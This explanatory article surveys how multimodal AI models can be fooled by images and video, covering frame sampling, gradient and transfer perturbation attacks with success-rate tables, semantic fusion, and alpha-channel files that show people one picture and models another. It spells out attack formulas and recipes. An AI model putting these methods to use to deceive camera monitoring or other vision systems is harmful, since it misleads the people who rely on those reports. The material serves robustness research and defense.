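# Visual deception of multimodal AI models by inputs people do not notice, and what it means for monitoring video

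## How multimodal models turn images and video into answers

A multimodal model is a large language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. Examples are Gemini, from Google, and Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which publishes the model's weights. A user can give such a model a dashboard camera clip and ask what the car ahead is doing, or a night of car park footage and ask whether anyone climbed the fence. Google lists anomaly detection among the uses of its newest video mode, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens*. In tasks like these, the model stands in for a person watching the footage, and anyone who relies on its answer assumes that a person would have agreed with it.

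A person and a model sometimes disagree about what an image or video shows. An attacker can change pixels by amounts people don't notice. A file can produce one picture on a screen and a different one inside the model's software. The model can also skip the part of a video in which an event happens. These failures are easier to understand after following one video from file to answer and noting what each step discards.

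### From file to answer

A two-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames, but it is an incomplete record even before a model processes it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls video a "partial" and "lossy" record because the camera catches only what is in view, and sensing, compression and editing remove more. Two different events can therefore leave the same footage. These losses affect human viewers as well as models. The losses that can make a person and a model see different things come later, once the file goes separately to each.

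Software first decodes the compressed file into frames, each a grid of pixels. The viewer's player and the model's operator use different programs for this, so their grids may differ. The operator's software then reduces each pixel to three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. If an image file also stores an alpha channel, a fourth value for how opaque each pixel is, the software discards that value or blends it into the colors at this point. Next, the software resizes the picture to dimensions the model can handle. Small lettering, distant faces and thin lines lose the most detail, and the exact result depends on the resizing formula.

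Models differ in how much visual detail they discard. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that encodes still images at their original size to avoid lossy resizing. But in its adaptive mode for video, the pixel budget grows with duration, and a two-minute clip falls in the lowest band, at an eighth of the full budget.

Most of the 3,600 frames never get that far, because of frame sampling, in which the software picks a few frames and drops the rest. By default Gemini takes one frame per second, which keeps 120 frames of the clip. Google's *Video understanding* guide warns that this rate may miss details in rapid motion or quick scene changes, and developers can set a different one. Many open models instead take a fixed number of frames however long the video is. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language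 Models* that 16 evenly spaced frames from a clip of exactly this length leave gaps of eight seconds, so a four-second event can fall entirely between two sampled frames. In an hour of footage, the same 16 frames would be four minutes apart.

Several recent Gemini models also offer what Google calls agentic processing, in which the model moves along the timeline and loads segments at frame rates and resolutions that depend on the question. Google says this uses up to 88 percent fewer tokens on long videos. Some footage still goes unexamined, but which footage depends on the model's guess about where to look instead of a fixed sampling rate.

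The surviving frames go to the vision encoder, a network that cuts each frame into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A smaller network, the projector, then converts these lists to the language model's format, often combining several into one. In Qwen3-VL, the projector compresses each two-by-two block of patches into a single visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) point out in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* that this design matters to an attacker because, for inputs of a given size, a token at a given position in the sequence always comes from the same region of the picture, whatever the picture shows.

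Qwen3-VL also encodes sampled frames in pairs. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) argues against merging neighbouring frames this way, because two sampled frames can differ a good deal when a person is moving or the viewpoint shifts. Keye-VL 1.5 instead compares each frame with the last one that received the full number of tokens. If the patches are more than 95 percent similar, the new frame gets 30 percent of that number. This saves computation on static scenes, but on footage from a fixed camera it could also give the fewest tokens to a frame in which one small figure has just appeared at the edge.

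All this thrift has a simple cause. A language model can take in only so much at once, and the pictures share that space with the text. Cao and colleagues write the constraint as

N · P + L ≤ B,

where N is the number of sampled frames, P the number of visual tokens per frame, L the length of the text and B the model's limit. More frames therefore mean fewer tokens for each frame, or a shorter text. One common compression shrinks a 14 by 14 grid of tokens to 7 by 7, which cuts the cost of 16 frames from 3,136 tokens to 784 and keeps a quarter of the spatial detail. Wu and colleagues name brief events and small objects among the things that strong compression can remove.

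Gemini uses far fewer tokens for a video frame than for a still image. Google's *Media resolution* page lists the figures for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 as about 70 tokens for a video frame by default, 280 at the high setting, and 1,120 for a still image. A frame taken from a video and submitted as a photograph therefore gets sixteen times as many tokens as it had in the video. Google considers 70 enough for most descriptions of actions and recommends the high setting for tasks that involve dense text or small details, which would seem to include reading a number plate or identifying an object in someone's hand.

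In the Qwen2.5-VL models, the visual tokens enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Qwen3-VL adds a written timestamp before each group of frames. The language model then generates its answer one token at a time, based on the visual tokens, the question and the words already written. It cannot return to the pixels unless it has a tool for loading more footage. Cao and colleagues argue that the language model relies on its expectations about text and underuses the visual evidence, so an object can be captured in the visual tokens and still be missing from the answer.

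An image classifier maps pixels to one label from a fixed list. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds and gives each box a label from its list. A multimodal model can instead output any word in its vocabulary. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* illustrates the difference with a picture of a traffic light and the question of whether to stop or go. A classifier built for this task would have two labels, but NVIDIA altered the picture so that the multimodal model answered "eject". Open-ended output also makes errors harder to catch, because a wrong description can be as fluent and detailed as a right one.

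### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early cases to 1988 and to 2004 work on spam filters, before modern image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples for deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they altered photographs that the classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly. The altered versions looked the same to people, but AlexNet labelled every one in the published sample an ostrich. Many of the altered images made for one network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different pictures.

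Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many pixel values. Suppose one unit of a network multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel value by the same small amount ε, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. Each change raises the sum, for a total of ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by one step out of 255 raises the sum by about 590 times m. Random noise of the same size hardly changes the sum, because its effects mostly cancel out. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes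 to add up in the same way, and their one-step attack worked on a wide variety of networks.

The computed change is called the perturbation. Its budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change, written as a fraction of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. At ε = 1/255, each value can rise or fall by one step or stay the same. At ε = 4/255, each value can change by at most 1.6 percent of the full range. Zhang and colleagues note that most attacks that transfer from one model to another have used budgets between 8/255 and 16/255.

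A second measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), describes the whole picture instead of its most altered pixel. For an 8-bit image it equals 20 · log₁₀(255/d) decibels, where d is the root-mean-square difference between the two versions in steps. Higher values mean a closer match. With a budget of ε = 4/255, the PSNR cannot fall below about 36 decibels, and with 8/255 it cannot fall below about 30. However, a PSNR of 30 decibels does not guarantee that every pixel change is small. A patch that covers one percent of the picture and differs from the original by 80 steps also scores 30 decibels, and anybody would see it. Studies use both measures as stand-ins for what people notice, but both measure only differences between pixels.

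An untargeted attack only has to make the model's output wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific output chosen by the attacker. Both are easy to score for a classifier but not for free text. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) counts an untargeted attack as successful when the text differs from the text for the clean image, and a targeted one only when the output matches the chosen text exactly. Taken literally, the untargeted rule would count a harmless rewording as a success, and the targeted rule would reject a description that is false in the intended way but worded differently. Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model separate questions and require it to name the false object, confirm that it is there and deny that the real one is. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a study's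 criterion, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the criterion.

It means just as little without knowing what access the attacker had. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make a chosen output more likely. Researchers study this setting mainly as a worst case. Nobody outside Google has Gemini's weights, so outsiders have to use other methods. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on open models, called surrogates, and hopes it also works on the target. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target and adjusts them based on its replies, using confidence scores if the service reveals them and only the answers if it doesn't. NIST reports that recent query-based attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

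An attacker may also have access to only part of a model, which matters more for multimodal models than it did for classifiers. Developers often build on publicly available vision encoders, and an attacker who knows the encoder can attack it without having the rest of the model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) classify 4 of the 65 works they tabulate as this partial-access kind, 36 as black-box, in which the attacker sees none of the model's internals, and 16 as white-box. Only 4 of the 65 deal specifically with video. Much of what researchers know about deceiving these models comes from still images, and applying it to video takes some care because frame sampling and resizing can discard a perturbation.

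### Three kinds of disagreement

Perturbations are only one reason a viewer and a model can disagree about what an image or video shows. The cases differ in what the viewer sees, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

With hidden content, the model reports something that a person looking at the same file cannot see. A perturbation too faint to notice can cause this, as can a file that decodes differently for the model and the person. Anyone who compares the model's answer with the picture will see the error immediately, but looking at the picture alone will not reveal it.

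People notice some changes but think nothing of them, such as a sticker on a road sign, some grain or a blurred corner. Research on adversarial examples long concentrated on changes nobody could see, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questioned that choice. It found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change. Attackers might prefer to go unnoticed, but they could usually succeed with changes people can see. NIST describes one such case. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used cropping, masking and blurring without any optimisation. Whether a change is hidden or only looks harmless depends on the viewer as well as the pixels. A perturbation of 16/255 may be invisible in foliage but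 obvious against a clear sky.

In the opposite case, omission, a person sees the content plainly but the model leaves it out of its answer. An attacker can cause this by placing a clip where sampling is likely to miss it, but it can also happen without an attacker. A real collision that takes half a second can fall between two frames sampled one second apart, and an operator who reads only the model's summary has no reason to open the footage.

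## Small pixel changes that alter what the model reports

To make a multimodal model describe a scene that is not in the picture, an attacker has to find the right combination of small changes among hundreds of thousands of pixel values. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's gradient to guide that search.

### Computing a perturbation

Let x be the original picture, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let t be the attacker's target. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

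minimise L(x + δ, t), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

and that keeps every value of x + δ between 0 and 1. The loss L is a number that falls as the model gets closer to the target, and ε is the budget.

The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeats the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues many times with smaller steps. In each round the attacker runs the current picture through the model, computes the gradient of the loss, and moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker then moves any value that is further than ε from where it started back to that limit (the "projection"). Zhang and colleagues moved values by half of one 8-bit step per round, for at most 500 rounds. At a budget of 4/255 a value can reach its limit in eight rounds, so most of the search goes into finding which values to raise and which to lower.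 At the end the attacker rounds the values to whole steps and saves an ordinary image file.

The choice of loss decides what kind of error the attacker gets. One option is to force an output. The attacker fixes a question, such as what the main object is, and a wanted answer of K tokens, y₁ to y_K, and minimises

L = −(1/K) · Σₖ log P(yₖ | earlier tokens of the answer, picture, question).

The loss reaches zero when the model assigns probability 1 to every token in the wanted answer. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier output-forcing attack that made LLaVA, an open model, produce a fixed string in 94 percent of attempts at 4/255. But the loss doesn't cover other questions a user might ask, so a model that answers "cat" to the attacker's question may still describe a dog when asked for a description.

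The other option ignores the text and works on the visual tokens. The attacker takes a second picture, one that shows the scene the model should report, resizes it to match the first, and looks for a perturbation that makes the two sets of tokens alike:

L = −average over i and s of cos( fₛᵢ(x + δ), fₛᵢ(x_target) ).

Here fₛᵢ is the token at position i in set s, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The index s covers the four sets of visual tokens that the language model in Qwen3-VL receives, one alongside the text and three in its early layers. Each token's position corresponds to a fixed region of the picture, so the attack matches each region with the same region of the target. The language model receives nothing else from the picture, so if all four sets matched the target's perfectly, it could not distinguish the two pictures,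 whatever question it was asked.

Another advantage of token alignment is that a single loss both adds the false object and removes the real one, because moving a token towards the cat also moves it away from the dog.

### Replacing a scene at 4/255 and below

Zhang and colleagues compared the two losses in September 2026, using the name TokRA for token alignment. They attacked the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL using 469 pairs of everyday photographs from 102 categories, with subjects ranging from closely related to unrelated. The model then answered four questions about each altered picture, each in a fresh conversation: what the main object was, what the picture showed in one sentence, whether the target object was present, and whether the original object was present. An attack counted as complete replacement only if the model named the target as the main object, said the target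 was present, and said the original was absent. The one-sentence description did not count because a model can choose what to mention first.

Token alignment achieved complete replacement in 8.7 percent of pairs at 2/255, 38.2 percent at 4/255, 64.4 percent at 8/255 and 72 percent at 16/255. The false object appeared in the model's answers at much smaller pixel changes than were needed to remove the real one. At 4/255, the answers confirmed the target in 80.6 percent of pairs, more than twice the rate of complete replacement. Output forcing's rate stayed at around 24 percent from 4/255 to 16/255, and it outperformed token alignment only on the question for which the attacker had optimised it.

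A third attack pulled the encoder's features towards the target before the projector, weighting some positions more than others. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the share of pairs in which the model denied the original object from 7 to 31 percent, but the attack almost always failed to make the model name the target, succeeding in fewer than 1 percent of pairs. Making the model deny one object and making it name another are evidently separate effects, so a study that measures only one will overstate how far an attacker controls the answer.

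The image result also held on the older Qwen2.5-VL, with 33.0 percent at 4/255 and 66.1 percent at 8/255. On Qwen3-VL, complete replacement at 4/255 rose from 38.2 percent to 50.1 percent when the researchers aligned only the three sets of tokens that go into the model's early layers and left out the main set.

Video was easier to attack than photographs. On 128 pairs of five-second clips, sampled at two frames per second, token alignment achieved complete replacement in 35.9 percent of pairs at 1/255 and 63.3 percent at 2/255. At 1/255, it had almost no effect on photographs. Sampling more frames gave little protection. When the researchers varied the number of frames between 4 and 20, and computed new perturbations each time, the rate stayed between 55 and 63 percent. Output forcing became less successful with more frames, falling from about 17 percent to 6 percent, perhaps because each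 frame adds evidence of the real scene that the attack has to override.

It is not clear why video is so much easier to attack. The clips and photographs come from different collections, and the video questions are looser, covering an "object or activity" and whether the clip "contains" the target. The third attack's results give some idea of how much the wording matters. At 1/255, it changed the named object in fewer than 2 percent of clips, but the model still reported that the target was present in 16 percent of clips, compared with 8 percent of photographs. After token alignment at 1/255, the model confirmed the target in 70.3 percent of clips, but it would probably have done so for some of them anyway. The strict figure is safer to rely on because the third attack scored zero on it at that budget.

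All these percentages come from tests under conditions unusually favorable to the attacker, who has the weights, knows the model's input resolution, and delivers the pixels without loss. Zhang and colleagues did not require a perturbation to survive compression or resizing, and they changed only the frames that the model would sample. If the operator uses a different frame rate, the model may sample frames that the attacker never changed. An attacker who did not know the rate would have to alter the whole clip, which the researchers did not test. They also used only one language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade the answers and did not check its grades against people's. On LLaVA-1.5, the search did not converge within 500 rounds, and they report no figures for that model.

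The study therefore measures how small a change can be and still make a model report a different scene when every practical obstacle is removed. Earlier targeted attacks of this kind had little success at 4/255 or below, which could have meant that models were robust to changes of that size. The results on the two Qwen models suggest instead that the earlier attacks were too weak, or used much of the allowed pixel change to make the attack transfer between models.

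### Semantic fusion

At 4/255, 42.4 percent of the image pairs under token alignment had an intermediate result, in which the model confirmed the target but either failed to name it as the main object or failed to deny the original. In many of these cases, the model described a single scene that combined both pictures. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion.

In one example, a film clip was altered at 1/255 so that its tokens resembled those of a clip of someone peeling a potato. Asked for a detailed description, Qwen3-VL reported a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but kept the woman, the outdoor setting and the watermark from the film clip. Asked for the main object, it answered "banana", which was in neither clip. In another case, a cat video altered towards a cooking video was described in detail as showing someone pouring a creamy sauce into a bowl, in a kitchen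 with a red-capped bottle and patterned tiles from the cat video.

Fusion also occurs in attacks that count as complete. In one case, the model described an altered picture of a dog on sunlit stone steps as a tabby cat on the same steps. In the published examples, the action or main object tends to come from the target and the setting from the original. Someone checking a model's report of a camera feed would recognise the location and background details, and might take them as a sign that the rest was right.

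When a picture and a text disagree, a model usually follows one of them, most often the text. Fusion happens when the disagreement is within the visual tokens themselves. The language model then produces a fluent description that accommodates both sides, and nothing in the wording shows that some of the evidence pointed to a different scene. A pass-or-fail score also hides this, because an attack that makes the model confidently describe a nonexistent sauce gets the same score as one that has no effect.

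### Why perturbations transfer

Transfer attacks can work on Gemini, GPT and Claude, whose weights are secret, because models from different companies encode pictures in partly similar ways. Many vision encoders descend from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or use similar training. They learn from huge collections of captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. A change that makes one such encoder detect fur has a fair chance of doing the same to another. The language models that process the encoders' output have less in common.

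Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested both routes on Bard, the chatbot that Google later replaced with Gemini. One set of perturbations moved the picture's encoding away from the original in three open encoders. The other made three open multimodal models output a chosen sentence. At 16/255, the first set fooled Bard on 22 of 100 pictures and the second on 10. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to vision encoders being similar to one another, while language models differ widely. The numbers are small, but the result matches the white-box comparison, in which attacking the visual tokens also worked better than attacking the text.

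A perturbation computed on one surrogate model tends to exploit that model's peculiarities, so past a certain point, fitting it more closely to the surrogate makes it less effective against other models. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took an established attack on picture-and-caption matching and removed its last optimisation stage. The attack then did slightly worse on the surrogate by its own measure, but its success rate against a model not used to compute the perturbation rose from 32.4 to 35.7 percent.

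One remedy is to average the losses of several surrogates, so that only changes that work on most of them remain. In a small test on 20 pictures, Dong and colleagues fooled Bard on at most one picture with a single surrogate encoder, two or three with a pair, and four with all three.

Random cropping is the other remedy, and it made the larger difference. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that perturbations that had failed to transfer resembled evenly spread noise with no recognisable content. In each round, their method, M-Attack, cuts out a different random region covering between half and all of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size, and moves its encoding closer to that of the target picture. Each part of the picture therefore has to suggest the target by itself, at varying positions and sizes, and the process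 does little to strengthen a pattern that works only in one exact alignment. The resulting perturbations contain shapes and details from the target.

Without cropping, the method reached its highest similarity to the target on the surrogate models but its lowest success on closed models, the same trade-off seen with the deleted stage. Rotating or shifting the picture was a fairly good substitute for cropping, but changing its colours was not. Li and colleagues combined cropping with three versions of CLIP that cut pictures into patches of different sizes. The small-patch versions added fine detail to the perturbation, and the large-patch version added overall structure. Using only one version reduced success by about 40 percent.

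Both remedies still rely on the surrogates to identify which parts of the picture matter, and the target may rely on other parts. VISTA, an attack from October 2026, identifies them from a multimodal model's answers instead. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover different parts of a picture with grey squares, question the model about each version, and record which squares change its answers most. They then compute a perturbation on eight open encoders and concentrate it on those parts. In one form of the attack, the attacker questions Qwen3-VL on their own computer and sends the target only the finished picture. In the other, the attacker questions the target itself, which takes 121 queries per picture and costs 15 to 21 cents.

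### Results on closed models

The main success rates in these studies differ partly because the studies define success differently. Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if Bard misidentified the main object, but not if it only got the colour, number or background wrong. In the two later studies, the model has to describe a particular false scene, shown in a second picture chosen by the attacker. The model captions both the altered picture and the attacker's picture, a language model scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.3 is enough to count as success. Both studies also report a stricter measure, the share of altered pictures whose captions match every keyword that people had assigned to the attacker's picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake".

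All the figures in this table are for still pictures at 16/255.

| Attack | What counts as success | GPT | Google | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | main object wrong | GPT-4V: 45% | Bard: 22% | not tested |
| M-Attack, Li and colleagues | similarity of 0.3 | GPT-4o: 95% | Gemini 2.0: 78% | Claude 3.5: 29% |
| M-Attack | all keywords | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| VISTA without queries, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | similarity of 0.3 | GPT-5: 93% | Gemini-3.5-Flash: 81% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 64% |
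| VISTA without queries | all keywords | 19% | 16% | 10% |
| VISTA with queries | similarity of 0.3 | GPT-5: 97% | Gemini-3.5-Flash: 85% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 70% |
| VISTA with queries | similarity of 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |

The 0.3 threshold seems to count few wrong answers as successes, although it looks low and the success rate falls steeply at higher thresholds. Three people judged 300 of the VISTA answers without seeing the automatic scores and found that 77.7 percent matched the meaning of the target image, compared with 79.3 percent under the automatic rule. The keyword figures show that the models usually reported something recognisable from the false scene but seldom all of it.

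Neither measure checks whether the answer still mentions the real object. Zhang and colleagues point out that under this kind of scoring, a caption that mentions both the dog and the cat can pass. The 93 percent for GPT-5 and the 38.2 percent for Qwen3-VL therefore do not show that GPT-5 is easier to fool. The GPT-5 figure comes from four times the budget and a test that such mixed captions can pass, while the Qwen3-VL figure counts only answers that deny what is really there.

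The table shows a large change since 2023. The attack on Bard failed on most pictures, even though any wrong object counted as a success. Eighteen months later, M-Attack got both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 to give the attacker's chosen description on most pictures. Bard no longer existed by then, and the 22 percent success rate against it isn't evidence of how vulnerable current Gemini models are.

Until 2026, these attacks succeeded much less often on Claude than on other models. The title of the M-Attack paper gives success rates over 90 percent, but only the GPT models reached them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 37 percent, was nearly as resistant as Claude 3.5. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran M-Attack against newer models, it succeeded 96 percent of the time on GPT-5, 81 percent on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 9 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 100 pictures per model, VISTA's small leads over M-Attack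 on GPT-5 and Gemini are within the margin of error, but its lead on Claude is far outside it. The version of VISTA with queries reached 70 percent on Claude, but only 19 percent when the researchers removed the probing with grey squares. Much of Claude's apparent robustness had come from attackers changing the wrong parts of the picture.

The pixel budget matters as much as the method. In the 2025 tests, M-Attack's success on GPT-4o fell from 95 percent at 16/255 to 82 percent at 8/255 and 26 percent at 4/255. The corresponding figures were 78, 46 and 11 percent for Gemini 2.0 and 29, 5 and 1 percent for Claude 3.5. Small budgets are less effective when the attacker lacks the model's weights. At 4/255, token alignment replaced the scene completely in over a third of white-box attempts, while transfer attacks mostly failed even by the lenient measure. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report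 results for VISTA at the two smaller budgets, but 23 of the 24 numbers are identical to those that Li and colleagues had published for M-Attack on older models. These results are therefore not evidence about GPT-5 or Gemini-3.5-Flash, and the overlap is a reason to treat the paper's other tables with some care.

Raising the limit on pixel changes makes them easier to see, though VISTA does not change every pixel by its full limit of 16 steps. Its images had an average PSNR of 30.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about eight steps.

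Letting a model reason before it answers gave little protection. M-Attack scored 94 percent on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and VISTA without queries reached 60 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, against 64 percent without it. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the models reason only in text, and the reasoning version of a model probably shares its vision components with the ordinary version. The reasoning would then start from visual tokens that already misrepresent the image.

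The wording of the question made little difference either. VISTA's success rate on GPT-5 stayed between 90 and 93 percent across four different requests for a description, and pictures that had fooled Bard still fooled it when the researchers rephrased the request. This is expected of attacks on the picture's encoding. An operator therefore cannot rely on asking the same model again in different words.

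All the closed-model results in the table come from still pictures, and the M-Attack and VISTA studies first shrank theirs to 224 by 224 pixels, much smaller than a frame from a modern camera. Zhang and colleagues mention two earlier attacks that transfer to unseen video models, but those only make the answers worse and don't make the model describe a scene the attacker chose. The 35.9 percent at 1/255 comes from white-box access to one open model, and no figure here shows that an outsider could do the same to a video sent to Gemini.

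### Uneven resistance

Some models resisted some attacks well, most strikingly Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model from Microsoft. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open models through the vision encoder alone. The encoder holds between 1.6 and 18 percent of a model's parameters, so this takes much less computation than attacking the whole model. On the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while optimising through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

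The researchers randomly paired 1,000 pictures with 1,000 targets. With pixel changes limited to about 13/255, Granite-Vision described 41 percent of the pictures like their targets, compared with 26 percent for FastVLM, 9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 2 percent for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the limit did not make the attack on Phi more successful. But when the researchers dropped the target and only tried to push the encoding away from the original, the main meaning of Phi's description changed in 93 percent of cases at the smallest limit, and no model resisted this attack better. An encoder that attackers can disrupt but not steer therefore offers a camera operator only modest reassurance, since the real event is missing from the report either way.

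The 2 percent success rate may also understate Phi's vulnerability. In the same experiment, the attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL only 9 percent of the time. Token alignment achieved complete replacement on the 7-billion-parameter version of that model in 66.1 percent of pairs, with a smaller perturbation budget and under a stricter test. The pictures and model sizes differed, and token alignment's search was ten times longer, but the encoder-only attack was probably weak. A low success rate applies only to the attack tested, and a later attack may do better, as VISTA did against Claude after M-Attack.

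Ren and colleagues tested an attack called SimVLA, which changed each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255, and newer GPT models seem to resist it better than older ones. It succeeded in 73 percent of cases on GPT-4.1 nano and 35 percent on GPT-5 nano, and in 72 percent on GPT-4.1 mini and 50 percent on GPT-5 mini. Among larger models, it succeeded in 56 percent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 45 percent on GPT-5.5. These rates would be alarming for such small changes, but the pixel changes do not appear to be responsible for them.

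But SimVLA also alters the text. It replaces one word of a picture's caption, changes the picture slightly, and tests whether the model reports that the two match. A model that answers no may simply be responding to the wrong word. In a related test of finding the right caption for a picture, changing only a word succeeded 29 percent of the time on an unseen model, while changing only pixels succeeded 8 percent of the time. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may therefore reflect better handling of altered captions as much as better vision. On a purely visual attack at 16/255, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o.

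The most recent closed models in any of these studies are GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their successors may have different encoders or be trained against these attacks, so the table doesn't show how well they would resist them.

When altered pictures failed to produce the attacker's target, Gemini 2.0 often gave a vague answer, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Li and colleagues examined failed attempts by three older attacks and found that 45 to 76 percent of Gemini 2.0's answers were vague, depending on the attack, compared with 6 to 21 percent for GPT-4o and 11 to 29 percent for Claude 3.5. Such an answer is useless as a description, but the user can tell from it that something is wrong with the picture.

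Studies disagree about how to score evasive answers, and the scoring determines whether GPT-4V or Bing Chat looks more robust. Attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time on GPT-4V, which Dong and colleagues attribute partly to its tendency to describe altered pictures vaguely. They succeeded 26 percent of the time on Bing Chat, which refused 30 percent of the same pictures because it found noise in them.

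A later Gemini model went further and named the problem. In Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, the aim was to make a model incoherent instead of steering it. The attack maximises the entropy of the model's next token,

H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is high when many tokens seem about equally likely, so the attacker is looking for a picture that leaves the model with no idea how to begin. The researchers computed such pictures from a screenshot of a website, using four open models. GPT-5.1 described one as a dramatic moment in a soccer match, while Gemini 3.0 said it appeared to be corrupted static or noise.

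Gemini's answer of "noise" is in a sense a point in its favour, but this test set no limit on the pixel changes. The perturbation was plainly visible, and a person would have said roughly the same. GPT-5.1 made the stranger error by reporting a football match when anyone could see there was none. When Hoscilowicz and Janicki limited the change to about two and a half steps per pixel value, the attack still disrupted the open models they had used to compute it, but every closed model they tried described the website correctly.

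## Files that people and models decode differently

Some attacks use a file that can be decoded into two different pictures, one by the viewer's software and the other by the software that prepares the model's input. Perturbations work because the model's vision encoder reacts to changes that people ignore, but these attacks succeed even when the model's vision is good. The model can correctly describe the picture it receives and still be wrong about what the person sees. The attacker needs no gradients, surrogates or queries, only some knowledge of how common programs read files.

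### Two pictures in one transparent file

Designers use the alpha channel for logos, web graphics and layers of video that go on top of other material. For each pixel its value, α, runs from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. A screen cannot show transparency, so the viewing program blends each pixel with a background. This blending, called compositing, follows the formula

P = α · C + (1 − α) · B,

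where C is the brightness in the file, B the brightness of the background and P the brightness on the screen, all on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. In a colour picture the formula applies separately to red, green and blue.

Software that prepares pictures for a model often deletes the transparency values α without blending, so the model receives the stored colors C while the viewer sees the blended picture P.

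A player with a black background shows a grey pixel with C = 0.8 and α = 0.25 as 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.2, a dark grey. The same pixel appears as 0.2 + 0.375 = 0.575 on a mid-grey background of 0.5, and as 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95 on white. The model receives 0.8 regardless of the background.

An attacker can therefore choose C for the model and P for the viewer, then solve for α. On a black background, α = P/C. Because α cannot exceed 1, the visible picture can be no brighter than the hidden one at any pixel. On a white background, α = (1 − P)/(1 − C), so the hidden picture can be no brighter than the visible one.

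The disguise works only on the background the attacker assumed. Here is the same pixel beside another that has a different hidden value but looks identical on black.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C, which the model receives | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| α | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| P on black | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P on mid-grey | 0.575 | 0.5 |
| P on white | 0.95 | 0.8 |

In a player with a black background, an area made of these two kinds of pixel looks evenly dark. On a grey or white background, the two kinds look different, and the hidden picture begins to show.

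The attacker also has limited control over colour, because one alpha value scales red, green and blue together. On a black background, it can darken a red car but cannot turn it blue. To combine two unrelated pictures, the attacker has to make both greyscale or change only the grey parts of a colour picture.

### AlphaDog and still pictures

Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, made 6,500 such pictures and tested the method on 80 open-source models and 20 commercial services. They read the open models' source code, probed the services from outside, and concluded that 98 of the 100 systems deleted the alpha channel. Any operator can repeat their check on a closed service by uploading a fully transparent picture whose stored colour is red. A service that deletes the channel will return "red", and one that composites will return "white" or "black".

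In one example, a browser shows a colour street scene with a grey speed-limit sign that says 20 miles per hour, but ChatGPT-4 read the sign as 75. In another, a browser shows a portrait of Joe Biden, but Amazon's Rekognition service identified it as Barack Obama with 99.9 percent confidence. Unlike in semantic fusion, the model receives no part of the sign or face that people see.

AlphaDog's success rate on the 98 systems was 100 percent, much higher than the rates for perturbations, because it exploits how programs read files. Once the software has deleted the alpha channel, the model receives a clean picture of the hidden scene, which any competent model will recognise. A small change to the software can therefore bring the rate down to zero without retraining the model.

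PNG files worked on all 20 services, while many services rejected TIFF, WebP or SVG files. The method does not work with ordinary JPEG files because they have no alpha channel.

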